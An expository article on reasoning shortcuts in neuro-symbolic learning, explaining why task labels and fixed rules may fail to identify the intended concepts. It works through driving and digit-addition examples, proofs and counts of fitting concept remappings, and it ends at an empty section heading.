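# Non-identifiability of learned concepts in neuro-symbolic systems: why several concept mappings can fit the same labels

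## How a neuro-symbolic system learns concepts from task labels

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into named properties, and the rules derive an answer from those properties. Developers usually train the whole system on the answers alone. The network often does not learn the properties developers expect, even though the rules seem to need the right properties to give the right answer. When several assignments of meaning to the properties produce the same answers, the training data cannot determine which one the network learns. Researchers call this the non-identifiability of the learned concepts.

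Suppose a car has to decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go, and its programmers supply the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and otherwise go. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses a case like this to show that the network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still get every training image right, even when the training set is exhaustive, because the car stops either way. If someone reuses the network in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are people in the road. Researchers call a solution with correct labels but wrong concepts a *reasoning shortcut*.

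### The parts of the system

A *concept* is a discrete, named property of the input that the rules refer to, such as "pedestrian present" or the value of a digit. The *concept extractor* f is a neural network that takes the input x and outputs predicted concepts c, or more often a probability for each possible value. The *background knowledge* K consists of the symbolic rules that link concepts to answers. Programmers fix these rules in advance, and we assume throughout that the rules are correct (some systems also learn their rules, which worsens the non-identifiability). An *inference layer* β applies the rules to the concepts and returns the final answer, called the *task label* y. Training supervises only this label. The *true concepts* g are the actual concept values for the input. They determine the correct label, but the system never receives them.

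In the driving example, x is the dashcam image and y is "stop" or "go". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, describes the example with three yes-or-no concepts: pedestrian, red light and green light. The rule uses only pedestrian and red light.

The other standard case is arithmetic. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) presented a programming language in which neural networks supply probabilities to a logic program. Their opening example adds two handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used collection of digit images. The concepts are the two digit values, and the rule is that the label equals their sum. Training uses only the sums, so Manhaeve and colleagues describe the digit classifier as "not explicitly trained by itself". They also said the trained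 classifier could be reused in any other task involving digits. *DeepProofLog* (2025) still trains on sums in the same way.

The 2026 overview uses a toy version of digit addition with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose the network reads each image separately. The intended reading fits both examples, but so does reading a 2 as 4, a 3 as 1, a 4 as 3 and a 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Shown a 4 and a 2, a network with this second reading would answer 7 instead of 6. The training set contains no such pair, so training doesn't penalise the mistake.

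### From concept probabilities to a label

DeepProbLog belongs to a family that the overview calls probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictors. These systems compute the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept vectors (complete assignments of values to the concepts) that are consistent with it:

p(y | x) = Σ_c 1[c and y together satisfy K] · p(c | x)

The term 1[…] equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. If the rules allowed several labels for the same concept vector, we would have to divide the sum by a normalising constant. In both running examples, each concept vector yields exactly one label, so the constant is one.

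Here is the sum for one image. Marconato and colleagues suppose in their overview that the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If it predicts the concepts independently of each other given the image, which is a modelling choice known as the *independence assumption*, the probability of each combination is a product:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Label under the rule |
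|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |

The probabilities of the three rows that lead to "stop" add up to 0.92. With k yes-or-no concepts the table has 2^k rows, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a circuit that can often compute the same sum with far less computation.

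Training adjusts the extractor's weights to maximise the average of log p(y | x) over the training examples. For this image, if the correct label is "stop", the score is log 0.92, or about −0.08. The best possible score is 0, reached when the correct label gets a probability of one. The whole formula is differentiable, so gradients can be computed through the rule and used to train the extractor. Manhaeve and colleagues do this with the chain rule, multiplying the effect of each concept probability on the label's probability by the effect of each network weight on that concept probability. In the example, a small rise in the red-light probability raises p(stop) by 0.8 times as much, and a small rise in the pedestrian probability raises it by 0.1 times as much. The gradient thus pushes both probabilities up, whatever the picture shows, and pushes harder on the concept to which the network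 already gives the higher probability.

This objective does not compare predicted concepts with true ones. If the extractor swapped the two probabilities for the same image, giving 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to "red light", the two middle rows of the table would trade values, but the total would still be 0.92 and the score would not change.

Images labeled "go" are more informative than images labeled "stop", because only one row of the table permits "go" while three permit "stop". A system that fits a "go" image perfectly therefore has to report no pedestrian and no red light. The probability of a green light drops out of the sum, so the network gets no training signal about it from this rule.

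### Other ways of applying the rules

Some neuro-symbolic systems do not compute this sum. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) lists fuzzy, loss-based and abductive methods alongside the probabilistic ones, and research on reasoning shortcuts has a standard example of each.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turns the rules into a penalty, which a developer adds with some weight to an ordinary loss. This Semantic Loss is, up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. For the image above with the label "stop", it is −log 0.92, the same quantity as before. After training, however, the network predicts the label by itself, and no inference layer stops it from breaking the rules. One of the paper's experiments applied a rule to the digit classes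 themselves rather than to hidden concepts. With 100 labelled MNIST images, a plain network reached 78.46% accuracy. Adding a penalty for violating the rule "exactly one class per image" on the unlabelled images as well raised this to 98.38%. Because that rule treats all ten classes alike, the network still needed the labelled images to learn which class corresponded to which digit.

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on those degrees. Training minimises one minus the degree to which the rules hold. The result depends on which arithmetic the developer picks. For "pedestrian or red light" at degrees 0.2 and 0.9, one common version of fuzzy logic gives 0.2 + 0.9 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.92, while another takes the larger value, 0.9.

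Abductive learning, which goes back to *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), infers concepts from the label. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop. The network predicts concepts, and a reasoning module checks whether they yield the correct label. If they do not, the module lists all the concept vectors that would, selects the one that best matches the network's current prediction, and trains the network on it as though it were the truth. The list can be long. When two two-digit numbers add up to 86, there are 87 ways to read the four images, and only one is right. Hu and colleagues worry mainly about instability, since a wrong selection can reinforce itself in later rounds. But the loop can also settle on the wrong concepts, because the module stops revising a misreading once it gives the correct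 sum.

These differences affect the gradients while the extractor spreads its probability over several concept vectors, but they disappear when it puts all its probability on one. Marconato and colleagues note in the overview that all four kinds of system then output the label that ordinary logic gives. If the extractor puts all its probability on 3 and 6 when the images show a 4 and a 5, every system therefore still outputs the correct sum, 9. Switching families may change which solution training finds, but the wrong solution still fits the labels, and the proof of non-identifiability depends on the rules and the data, not on the details of any one design.

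### Why the concepts go unlabelled

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts too, but the main obstacle is cost. A log of when a human driver braked could supply "stop" and "go" labels with almost no extra work, whereas marking every pedestrian and traffic light means inspecting each frame. Concept bottleneck models, which are networks that predict named concepts and then use them to predict a class, face the same problem because they typically train on concept labels. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes labelling data for each concept as costly enough to hold back practical adoption. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that annotating a full dataset was computationally infeasible, and uses annotations for at most 1,000 images per concept instead.

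Digit addition partly hides this problem because MNIST comes with a label for every digit. Experimenters use those labels to compute the sums, then withhold the digit labels from training, so they can check afterwards what the network learned. A company with a million unannotated dashcam images has no such labels to check against.

Another reason for omitting concept labels, besides money, is that many people have assumed the rules make them unnecessary. Marconato and colleagues reported in 2023 a "general consensus" that background knowledge constrains the learned concepts to behave as expected. The 2026 overview connects this assumption to a habit from logic programming. Somebody who writes a program to add two digits might create ten predicates for the possible values of the left digit and ten for the right, name them accordingly, and rely on those names in the rules. This is safe in an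 ordinary program because the programmer also controls when each predicate is true, but in a neuro-symbolic system the network determines that. If the network receives both images at once, it may well use the first ten predicates for the right digit and the other ten for the left, and the sum is the same.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this sort of naming in 1976, in a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes via the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. McDermott wrote that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and would do better to call it "G0034" and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it understands something. Similarly, if the driving rule is written as "G0034 or G0035 means stop", training proceeds exactly as before, with the same images, labels and gradients, because the word "pedestrian" was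 there only for the human reader.

### Telling things apart and knowing what they are

The *symbol grounding problem* is the older question of how a symbol comes to stand for something in the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared a purely symbolic system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad proposed a hybrid system, somewhat like those above, in which a neural network connects the elementary symbols to objects through sensory input.

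Harnad's proposal distinguishes two abilities. To *discriminate* is to make a relative judgement about whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different. To *identify* is to make an absolute judgement that assigns an input to a named category, such as calling an animal a horse and not a mule or a donkey. Harnad points out that one can tell things apart without knowing what they are. His network learns to identify inputs because the feedback it receives includes their names. A neuro-symbolic system trained on task labels gets feedback only about the task, such as the sum or whether to stop, and none about the names.

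The toy digit network and a driving network can both predict every training label correctly while getting the concepts wrong. The digit network reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, so it tells the four digits apart perfectly but identifies none of them correctly. The driving network does worse because it reports "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, so its concepts don't separate the two.

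Concepts are *identifiable* when every system that uses the correct rules and fits the correct labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) warned that rules and labels together may not guarantee this, depending on how the rules and the training data are structured. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) still described it as unclear whether and when a set of constraints leaves only one possible mapping.

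## Why task labels do not fix the concepts

We can prove that labels and rules may leave room for the wrong concepts, but the proof needs a description of where the data come from. Marconato and colleagues give one in their 2026 overview. An image x appears with some probability p*(x), the image determines the true concepts g, and the rules turn those concepts into the label y:

p*(x, g, y) = p*(y | g; K) · p*(g | x) · p*(x)

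The star marks the true process, so f* and β* are the counterparts of the system's learned f and β. Both output probability distributions, f* over concept vectors and β* over labels.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues described the process in the opposite direction, with the true concepts and incidental style, such as a person's handwriting, producing the image through an invertible function. Anyone who knew the function could therefore recover the concepts from the pixels. In both versions, the concepts can be inferred from the image and the label from the concepts.

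### Three assumptions about the data

*Completeness* means that the concepts contain everything about the image that matters to the label. Once we know g, the image does not help us predict y any better. This fails in the overview's toy case of a training image labeled 23, because two digits cannot add up to more than 18. Completeness can also fail in real driving data. Suppose the "stop" and "go" labels come from a log of when human drivers braked, and one driver stopped for a siren behind the car, which the dashcam image does not show.

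Annotated data can have a similar gap. BDD-OIA is a dataset of real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions for each frame. Marconato and colleagues found that many frames labelled "turn left" are annotated as lacking the concepts that the rules require for a left turn. They attribute this to poor annotation, so the recorded concepts are incomplete even though the true ones may be complete.

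Another assumption is that each input has *one true concept vector*, so f* puts all its probability on a single combination. The overview treats both digit addition and BDD-OIA as satisfying this assumption, which is more plausible for digits than for traffic. When a parked van hides half of a crossing, the image does not show whether a pedestrian is behind it. Some handwritten digits are also ambiguous and could be a 1 or a 7.

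The remaining assumption is that the rules give *one label per concept vector*. Digit addition and the simple driving rule satisfy it. Medical diagnosis often does not, because the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* lists diagnosis, with rules that relate symptoms to conditions, among the uses of these systems. The rule for left turns in BDD-OIA is a borderline case. Under this rule, "turn left" is a correct label if something permits the turn, such as a green left-turn light, and nothing forbids it, such as an obstacle. The implication goes only one way, so either label is allowed when the condition fails. In their analysis, the researchers counted every such case as "do not turn left", which satisfies the assumption.

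The central result needs only completeness. The other two assumptions make it easier to describe what the wrong solutions look like.

### The proof

Suppose the network can represent any function from images to concept distributions, and the inference layer gives the same label as the true rules for every definite concept vector. Suppose also that training uses the whole distribution of images instead of a finite sample. Training then maximises the expected value of log p(y | x).

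The first step is to find out which systems reach the highest possible score. For a single image x, the expected score splits into two parts:

Σ_y p*(y | x) · log p(y | x) = −H(p*(· | x)) − KL(p*(· | x) ‖ p(· | x))

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the true label is for this image, and no choice of network can change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's label distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. A system therefore reaches the maximum exactly when

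β(f(x)) = β*(f*(x))

for every image, apart from a set of images with total probability zero. The maximum is attainable, because the true extractor paired with the true rules attains it.

In the driving example, each image has one correct label, so the entropy is zero and the divergence is −log of the probability the system gives that label. The network can reduce the divergence to zero by putting all its probability on any combination of concepts that yields the label.

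*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* proves an earlier form of this theorem for finite training sets, with a shorter proof. Probability given to concept vectors that violate the rules adds nothing to the sum for the correct label. If each vector yields one label, a system is therefore optimal exactly when, for each training example, it gives all its probability to vectors that yield the correct label. The true vector is one of these, but the sum gives it no more weight than the others.

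The second step is to build a rival to the true extractor, f*. Suppose β* is not *injective*, meaning that it sends two different concept distributions, p and p′, to the same label distribution q. Suppose also that q is the true label distribution for a group of images with positive probability. Define a new extractor f that outputs p for these images, or p′ wherever f* already outputs p, so that f differs from f* on the whole group. For all other images, let f agree with f*.

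The new extractor f differs from the true extractor f* on every image in the group. Yet β*(f(x)) = β*(f*(x)) for all images, because p and p′ both lead to q. By the first step, f reaches the maximum score. At least two extractors are therefore optimal, and the labels cannot determine which one the network learns.

In driving, for example, p could put all its probability on "pedestrian, no red light" and p′ all of it on "red light, no pedestrian". Both lead to "stop". The rival extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian" for every image that shows a pedestrian but no red light, and it is correct on all other images.

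The proof also shows that if β* is injective, only the true concepts can produce the true labels, so an optimal system must have learned them. Few tasks have an injective β*, because there are usually far more concept vectors than labels. The driving rule with three yes-or-no concepts has eight concept vectors and two labels. Digit addition has 100 pairs of digits and 19 sums. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA have about two million combinations before the rules exclude any, while its four yes-or-no actions have at most 16.

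### Why more data and correct rules do not help

More examples would help if each one were labeled with the concepts the network is supposed to learn, as in ordinary supervised learning, but here each one has only a task label. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the true label distribution, but the proof already assumes unlimited data, and both of its extractors match that distribution exactly.

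It also assumed correct labels and rules. The rules are even complete, in that the true concepts always determine the label. But we would need the label to determine the concepts, and adding correct labels does not achieve that.

This is easy to check with a parity task from the 2023 paper. The true concepts are three bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. There are only eight possible inputs, so the training set can contain them all. If the network reports the opposite value for the first two bits and the correct value for the third, all eight labels are still right, because reversing two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd. Further training would therefore give the network no example that contradicts this concept mapping.

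According to the overview, Yang and colleagues (2024) and He and Li (2025) reached matching conclusions by studying error rates instead of comparing optimal solutions. These results all allow for training that happens to find the intended concepts, but the score does not favor them over the unintended ones.

### From networks to maps between concepts

A network for dashcam images may have millions of weights, and there is no limit to the images it could receive. Listing all the optimal networks is hopeless. Fortunately, we can describe what a network gets wrong with a much smaller object, the *concept remapping* α. For each combination of true concepts g, it gives the average output of the extractor over all the images with those concepts:

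α_f(g) = E[f(x)], where x ranges over images whose true concepts are g

For the driving rule, α is a table with one row for each combination of pedestrian and red light. Suppose that for images showing only a pedestrian, the network predicts "pedestrian only" 80% of the time and "red light only" the other 20%. The "pedestrian only" row then contains a probability of 0.8 for "pedestrian only" and 0.2 for "red light only". If each image has one true concept vector, the true extractor f* corresponds to the *identity*, the table in which every combination maps to itself.

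Different networks can have the same α because α averages over images. For example, a network that gives a wrong combination probability one on a fifth of the images, and is certain and correct on the rest, has the same α as a network that gives the correct combination 0.8 and that same wrong combination 0.2 on every image. Networks can't differ in this way when α is *deterministic*, meaning that each row puts all its probability on one combination. An average of probabilities equals one only if all of them equal one, again ignoring images with total probability zero. So if α maps "pedestrian only" to "red light only" with probability one, the network must do the same for practically every image of a lone pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues use this argument to show that deterministic remappings of the training combinations correspond one to one with extractors that treat all images of the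 same combination alike.

For probabilistic systems, the same paper also shows that a network's training score on images is never higher than the score of its α on concept combinations. The proof uses Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average). When every image has one correct label, both scores have a maximum of zero, which they reach only when the correct label always has a probability of one. A network is therefore optimal exactly when its α is, so we can ignore the pixels and ask which tables give the right labels.

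The overview uses this to define a reasoning shortcut formally. A remapping α is a *reasoning shortcut* for an inference layer β if it meets three conditions:

- α is not the identity.
- The network is able to learn an extractor that produces α.
- β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the *support*, the set of true combinations that occur in the training data.

The newer definition applies the term to the table, whereas the 2023 paper used it for the network's faulty concept distribution.

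*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* suggests a looser practical standard, under which a network has the correct concepts if its most probable concept vector is the true one for every image in the data. A network that always gives 0.6 to the truth and 0.4 to another combination with the same label passes, although its α is not the identity and it is a reasoning shortcut under the formal definition. The looser standard is enough for someone who uses only the top prediction, but anyone who also uses the probabilities, for instance to decide when to call a human, needs the stricter one.

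### A renaming, a collapse and a mixture

The driving rule is small enough to show three different shortcuts in full:

| True concepts | Label | Renaming | Collapse | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | stop | pedestrian only | red light only | half red light only, half pedestrian only |
| pedestrian only | stop | red light only | red light only | half red light only, half pedestrian only |
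| both | stop | both | red light only | half red light only, half pedestrian only |

All of them send "neither" to itself, as any system that fits the "go" images must, and they differ only in the "stop" rows.

The renaming swaps the two concepts but still gives each of the four true combinations a different output, so an engineer who knew about the swap could undo it by exchanging the names. The collapse reports a red light alone for all three stopping situations, so exchanging names cannot undo it.

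The mixture is optimal for a system that adds up probabilities, because both halves lead to "stop", which therefore gets a probability of 1. The same holds for any weights, so a task with two deterministic solutions, counting the intended one, also has infinitely many mixed ones. Some systems cannot represent all of them. DeepProbLog predicts the concepts independently, so if it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, "neither" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the probability of "stop" drops to 0.75. But it can give a red light a probability of 1 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.5, since both resulting combinations mean "stop".

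The definition refers to a particular inference layer because a mixture can be optimal under one layer but not another. Logic Tensor Networks, with the fuzzy "or" that computes a + b − ab, would assign the half-and-half output a truth value of only 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, so this mixture is not optimal for them. The renaming and the collapse are shortcuts for every kind of system, because all of them apply the rules in the same way to definite concepts.

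If each concept vector has one label, every optimal solution of a probabilistic system is a mixture of optimal deterministic ones, so ruling out the deterministic shortcuts also rules out the mixed ones. Marconato and colleagues prove that this can fail when a concept vector allows several labels. For example, drivers must stop at a red light and go at a green one, but may do either at amber. If they stop at half of the amber lights, a system that outputs "amber" predicts this correctly, but so does a system that outputs "red" and "green" with equal probability. Neither "red" nor "green" alone would fit the amber images, so this shortcut is a mixture of deterministic mappings that are not themselves solutions.

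### Combinations that never occur in training

The formal definition requires α to give correct labels only for combinations in the training data, but α counts as a shortcut if it differs from the identity on any combination. The term "shortcut" therefore covers both concept errors on combinations in the training data and concept errors on combinations outside it.

A network can get the concepts wrong on combinations it trained on, as in the renaming and the collapse, where the error is hidden because the predicted labels are still correct. It can also fail on a combination that never appeared in training. Suppose the training images contain red lights and pedestrians but never both together. A network could learn the right concepts for every training image and still output "neither" for a pedestrian at a red light. The car would then drive on. Because the label is also wrong in this case,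 a test set that includes the missing combination would reveal the error.

More data can help with this second kind of error. If the developers add images with both a pedestrian and a red light, an optimal network can no longer report "neither" for them. But it can still report "red light only", because the label is "stop" either way. Unless the network happens to choose the right concepts, the new images turn a visible failure into a hidden one. All shortcuts come from wrong concepts on the training data only when those data contain every combination.

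Gaps in the data can also cause a network to learn wrong concepts for the combinations that do occur. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* considers digit addition with only four pairs: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that reads each image separately could read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7, and still predict every sum correctly: 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. The network has seen each of these digits many times, but the training data lacks the pairs that would rule this reading out. A single example of 0 + 0 = 0 would be enough, because two digits add up to zero only if both are zero.

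### How this differs from learning spurious features

Machine learning researchers already used the word "shortcut" for a better-known problem, in which a classifier relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Marconato and colleagues mention watermarks, background pixels and text printed on X-ray scans as examples. If most scans of sick patients come from one hospital, a network can learn to recognise that hospital's stamp instead of the disease.

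A network with such a shortcut uses the wrong part of the image, whereas the network in the driving example may use the right part. A pedestrian is a reason to stop, but the network detects the pedestrian as a "red light". An engineer who checked which pixels led to the decision to stop would see nothing odd. They would have to check which pixels led to the concept "red light" to notice the problem.

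The remedies also differ. A spurious correlation depends on how the data were collected, so scans from other hospitals will break it. The link between pedestrians and stopping holds wherever the rule holds, and the parity task shows that a reasoning shortcut can persist even when the training set contains every possible input. The two problems overlap when a biased selection of data leaves out informative combinations, as with the four sums above. Measuring accuracy on more data of the same kind reveals neither problem.

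A neuro-symbolic system can have the older problem of relying on spurious input features, with or without also learning bad concepts. The 2023 paper cites work by Stammer and colleagues on systems that rely on such features even though their concepts are good.

The phrase "reasoning shortcut" has yet another meaning in research on question answering. The overview mentions a 2019 study by Jiang and Bansal of questions that should take two steps to answer. To name the city in the Orange Free State where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, a model should first identify Tolkien and then look up his birthplace. It can instead pick Bloemfontein because the question mentions the Orange Free State. That model skips a reasoning step, whereas the driving system carries out every step of its rule on concepts with the wrong meaning.

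### The comparison with independent component analysis

A similar problem arises in *independent component analysis*, a statistical method for recovering hidden sources from mixtures of them. For example, two microphones might each record a blend of two people talking at once. If the blending is linear and at most one source follows a normal distribution, assuming that the sources are independent is enough to separate them. The method cannot recover their order or volume, because swapping the labels on the two voices, or doubling one voice and halving its share in each blend, leaves the recordings unchanged.

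Users of the method accept swapped outputs because they can listen to them and decide who is who. A swap is more serious in a neuro-symbolic system, whose rules refer to each concept by name. It attaches those names to the wrong concepts, which can send the autonomous ambulance through a crossing with people on it.

When the blending can be any nonlinear function, independence is no longer enough, and very different sets of sources can produce the same recordings. A second analysis of the same data may then give a different answer, much as two training runs of a neuro-symbolic system may learn different concepts that predict the labels equally well. Researchers have restored identifiability in the nonlinear case, for example by using several views of the same sources, observing an extra variable, or limiting the blending functions. Marconato and colleagues expect many of these techniques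 to carry over to neuro-symbolic systems, but as of August 2026 they knew of no work investigating the connection.

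## Counting the concept mappings that fit the labels

A deterministic concept remapping is a finite table, so we can count how many such tables fit a task's labels before training a network. For many systems, if only the intended table fits, perfect label predictions guarantee correct concepts.

### The formula

Marconato and colleagues proved the counting theorem in 2023. It relies on all three assumptions about the data: completeness, one true concept vector per input, and one label per concept vector. In the form that Marconato and colleagues use in their 2026 overview, the number of deterministic reasoning shortcuts is

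Σ_α 1[β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support] − 1

The sum runs over all deterministic remappings α that the network can learn. A remapping adds one if it gives the correct label for every training combination, and zero otherwise. The −1 removes the identity, which always fits.

A task therefore has deterministic shortcuts whenever the result is greater than 0. The overview gives the threshold as "greater than 1", but this would miss a task with exactly one shortcut. The slip may come from an older convention that counts the identity. The 2023 theorem and *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) both use that convention, so 1 is the right threshold for their totals. To keep the conventions apart, we call every remapping that gives the right labels, including the identity, a *fitting* map, and every fitting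 map except the identity an *unintended* map.

The result depends on four things:

- The *background knowledge* determines which concept vectors lead to the same label, and so which ones a map can exchange unnoticed.
- The *support* determines for how many combinations a map has to give the right label.
- The *training objective* determines what it means to fit. The formula above requires only correct labels, but developers can require more. For example, they can also train the system to reconstruct each image from its concepts, which penalises a map that reads two different digits as the same value.
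- The *family of learnable maps* is the list of candidates, and it depends on the structure of the network. If a network reads each digit image separately, its reading of one digit cannot depend on the other.

### Three counts by hand

The XOR rule ("exclusive or") gives two bits the label 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are four combinations of bits, and a map can send each of them to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. Suppose the network can learn all of them and the training data contain all four combinations. The combinations 00 and 11 both have the label 0, so a fitting map can send each of them to either 00 or 11, which gives 2² possibilities. The same goes for 01 and 10, which both have the label 1. So 2² · 2² = 16 maps fit, and 15 are unintended. Three of the 15 only exchange combinations with the same label, and the other 12 merge at least two combinations into one.

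This count drops if the network reads each bit separately and uses the same reader for both. There are four such readers: one reads 0 and 1 correctly, one swaps them, one always outputs 0 and one always outputs 1. The two constant readers get some labels wrong, but the swapping reader gets them all right. That leaves one unintended map instead of 15, with the same rule and data.

For the driving rule with two concepts, pedestrian and red light, suppose again that all four combinations occur and the network can learn any map. Only "neither" leads to "go", so a fitting map must send it to itself. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", and a fitting map can send each of them to any of the three. This gives 1¹ · 3³ = 27 fitting maps, of which 26 are unintended. Five of the 26 rearrange the three "stop" combinations and lose no information, 18 map them onto two combinations, and three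 map them all to one.

If the training images never show a pedestrian and a red light together, a fitting map can send that combination to any of the four combinations, including "neither". The number of fitting maps then rises from 27 to 1 · 3 · 3 · 4 = 36.

The toy digit task has two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one reader for all images. The reader can assign any value from 0 to 9 to the image of a 4, and the sum then fixes its value for the 5, which gives ten possibilities. It can assign any value from 0 to 5 to the image of a 3, which fixes its value for the 2 and gives six possibilities. Of the 10,000 ways to read the four digits, 10 · 6 = 60 fit both labels, and 59 of those are unintended. Of these 59, 35 keep the four digits distinct. The other 24 give the same value to two digits from different examples. In one that Marconato and colleagues mention, 2 and 5 both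 become 4, while 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 5.

These numbers cover only the four digits in the training data. The formal definition of a shortcut also includes errors outside the data, and the reader could assign any value to each of the six missing digits. Counting those choices multiplies the 60 by 10⁶. The smaller number is more informative because nobody expects a network to recognise digits that were not in its training data.

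A few well-chosen examples can reduce the count of unintended mappings to zero. Marconato and colleagues add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. To fit 5 + 5 = 10, the reader must read a 5 correctly, and to fit 4 + 5 = 9 it must then read a 4 correctly. That leaves six possibilities for 3 and 2, and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out all but the correct one.

### How quickly the count grows

The XOR and driving counts follow the same pattern. Suppose M concept vectors lead to a certain label, all of them occur in training, and the network can learn any map. A fitting map must send each of the M vectors to a vector with the same label, so it has M options for each. The choices are independent, so there are M · M · … · M = M^M ways to make them. Each label contributes a factor of this kind, and the total number of fitting maps is the product over all labels:

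Π_y M_y^(M_y)

where M_y is the number of concept vectors that lead to label y. The product has to run over labels. The version that Bortolotti and colleagues print in their benchmark paper runs over all concept vectors instead, which for XOR would give 256. That is the number of all maps, including those that get labels wrong.

Adding a concept that the rule ignores can greatly increase the number of fitting maps. If we add "green light" to the driving rule, two concept vectors lead to "go" and six lead to "stop". If all eight occur in training, the number of fitting maps rises from 27 to 2² · 6⁶ = 186,624. For digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits and a network that receives both images at once, the number is about 5 × 10⁷⁸. If one shared reader instead processes each image separately, only the identity fits the same 100 pairs, because they include pairs of equal digits, and the reader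 can fit a sum such as 7 + 7 = 14 only by mapping 7 to 7.

The product equals one only if every label has exactly one concept vector. For example, Marconato and colleagues compare the rules "C₁ or C₂" and "the label is 2C₁ + C₂", where each concept is 0 or 1. The "or" rule has the same 27 fitting maps as the driving rule, but 2C₁ + C₂ gives each combination its own label, from 0 to 3, so only the identity fits. When a rule gives several combinations the same label, the only ways to rule out every unintended map are to limit the maps the network can learn or to train it on more than this task's labels.

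The formula counts the maps that fit the labels but does not measure how likely training is to find each one. For the driving rule, 26 of the 27 fitting maps are unintended, but training does not pick a fitting map at random, so the chance of learning an unintended one is not necessarily 26 in 27. Some maps may be much easier for a network to learn than others.

### When a count of zero is enough

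The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, so a count of zero would not rule out mixed shortcuts if they could exist without deterministic ones. Marconato and colleagues had already shown that they cannot in probabilistic systems where each concept vector has one label. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues found a more general condition, which they call *extremality*, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025).

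Take two concept vectors c and c′ with different most probable labels, and a system that gives probability λ to c and 1 − λ to c′. The inference layer β satisfies extremality if, for all such pairs and every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max( max_y β(c)_y , max_y β(c′)_y )

The left side is the highest probability any label receives when the system splits its probability between c and c′, and the right side is the highest when it puts all of it on one of them. Splitting probability between concept vectors that lead to different labels must therefore make the system less confident. In digit addition, for instance, if DeepProbLog gives probability 0.7 to the digits 0 and 1, which sum to 1, and 0.3 to the digits 0 and 2, which sum to 2, then the label 1 has probability 0.7. It would have probability 1 if the system put all its probability on the first pair.

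The 2025 paper prints this condition with ≤ instead of <, but the proof uses the strict inequality, as does the definition in the 2026 overview. With ≤, every inference layer would satisfy the condition when c and c′ each lead to a label with certainty, because the right side is then 1 and no probability exceeds 1.

The identifiability theorem for fixed rules applies when the three assumptions about the data hold, the inference layer satisfies extremality, and the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero. Every system that reaches the maximum score then has the identity as its concept remapping, and its extractor agrees with the true one on practically every image.

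The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal system has a remapping that mixes the identity with some other deterministic map a. Since there are no deterministic shortcuts, a must give the wrong label for at least one training combination g. The extractor can produce the mixture in two ways:

- It can commit to one concept vector on each image, choosing g for some images of this combination and a(g) for the rest. The images for which it chooses a(g) then get the wrong label.
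- It can hedge between g and a(g) on individual images. These two vectors lead to different labels, so by extremality no label gets a probability of 1 on those images, not even the correct one.

Either way, the system scores below the maximum, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal. Bortolotti and colleagues give this argument for mixtures of two maps. For probabilistic systems, Marconato and colleagues show that every optimum is a mixture of optimal deterministic maps, a result that also covers mixtures of three or more.

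### Which systems satisfy extremality

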